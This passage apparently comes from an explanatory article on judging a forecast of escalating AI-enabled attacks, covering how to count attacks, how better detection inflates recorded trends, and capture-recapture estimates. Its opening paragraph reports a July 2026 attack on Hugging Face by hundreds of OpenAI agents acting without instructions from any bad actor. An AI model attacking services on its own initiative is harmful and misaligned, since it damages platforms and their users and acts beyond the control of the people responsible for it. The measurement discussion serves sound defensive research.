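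Cyberattacks raise similar questions about what to count. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents, so it could count as one attack or as hundreds. Perhaps it should not count at all, because the agents acted without instructions from any bad actor.

This vagueness makes it impossible to judge the forecast fairly. If any AI-written toxic post counts as an attack, the forecast was almost certainly right, but too easy to fulfil. Counting only separate, successful operations would require someone to define success and then find enough operations that meet the definition.

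To test the escalation curve, researchers would need the dates of successive attacks by the same group. Even a reliable record of daily attacks would not confirm the curve, because Johnson applied it to single provinces and groups, whereas the forecast covers social media worldwide. If 100 groups each attack once every 100 days, there is one attack a day on average, although no group is escalating.

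### More attacks or more detection?

AI-enabled attacks are easy to miss, unlike insurgent killings of soldiers, which the military would almost always notice. AI developers publish reports of misuse they find on their own services, but these reports probably omit attacks that use models run on the attackers' own computers. Johnson and colleagues expected most bad actors to use such models. Incident databases that depend on news coverage can undercount attacks once they become frequent, because journalists lose interest in daily events. Official bodies may disclose an operation long after it began, so announcement dates are a poor guide to attack dates.

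Better detection can make attacks appear to escalate rapidly when their true rate is constant. If attackers carry out 200 attacks every month and investigators improve from finding 5% of them to finding 30%, recorded attacks rise from 10 to 60 a month, and the average gap between them shrinks from three days to half a day. Recorded attacks can also stay at 60 a month while actual attacks triple from 200 to 600, if better AI makes attacks harder to recognise and the share found falls from 30% to 10%.

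Researchers can partly separate the two effects by running the same detection software on old and new posts. They can also mix known AI-generated posts into the material and measure what share the software finds. They have to repeat this measurement as AI models improve, since a detector that works on GPT-2 may fail on a newer model.

Another method, borrowed from ecology, can estimate the total number of attacks from two independent lists. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The two lists of attacks serve as the two catches. If one list has 60 attacks, the other has 40 and 12 appear on both, the estimated total is 60 × 40/12 = 200. The estimate will be too low if both lists tend to include the same conspicuous attacks, which is likely when investigators read each other's reports.
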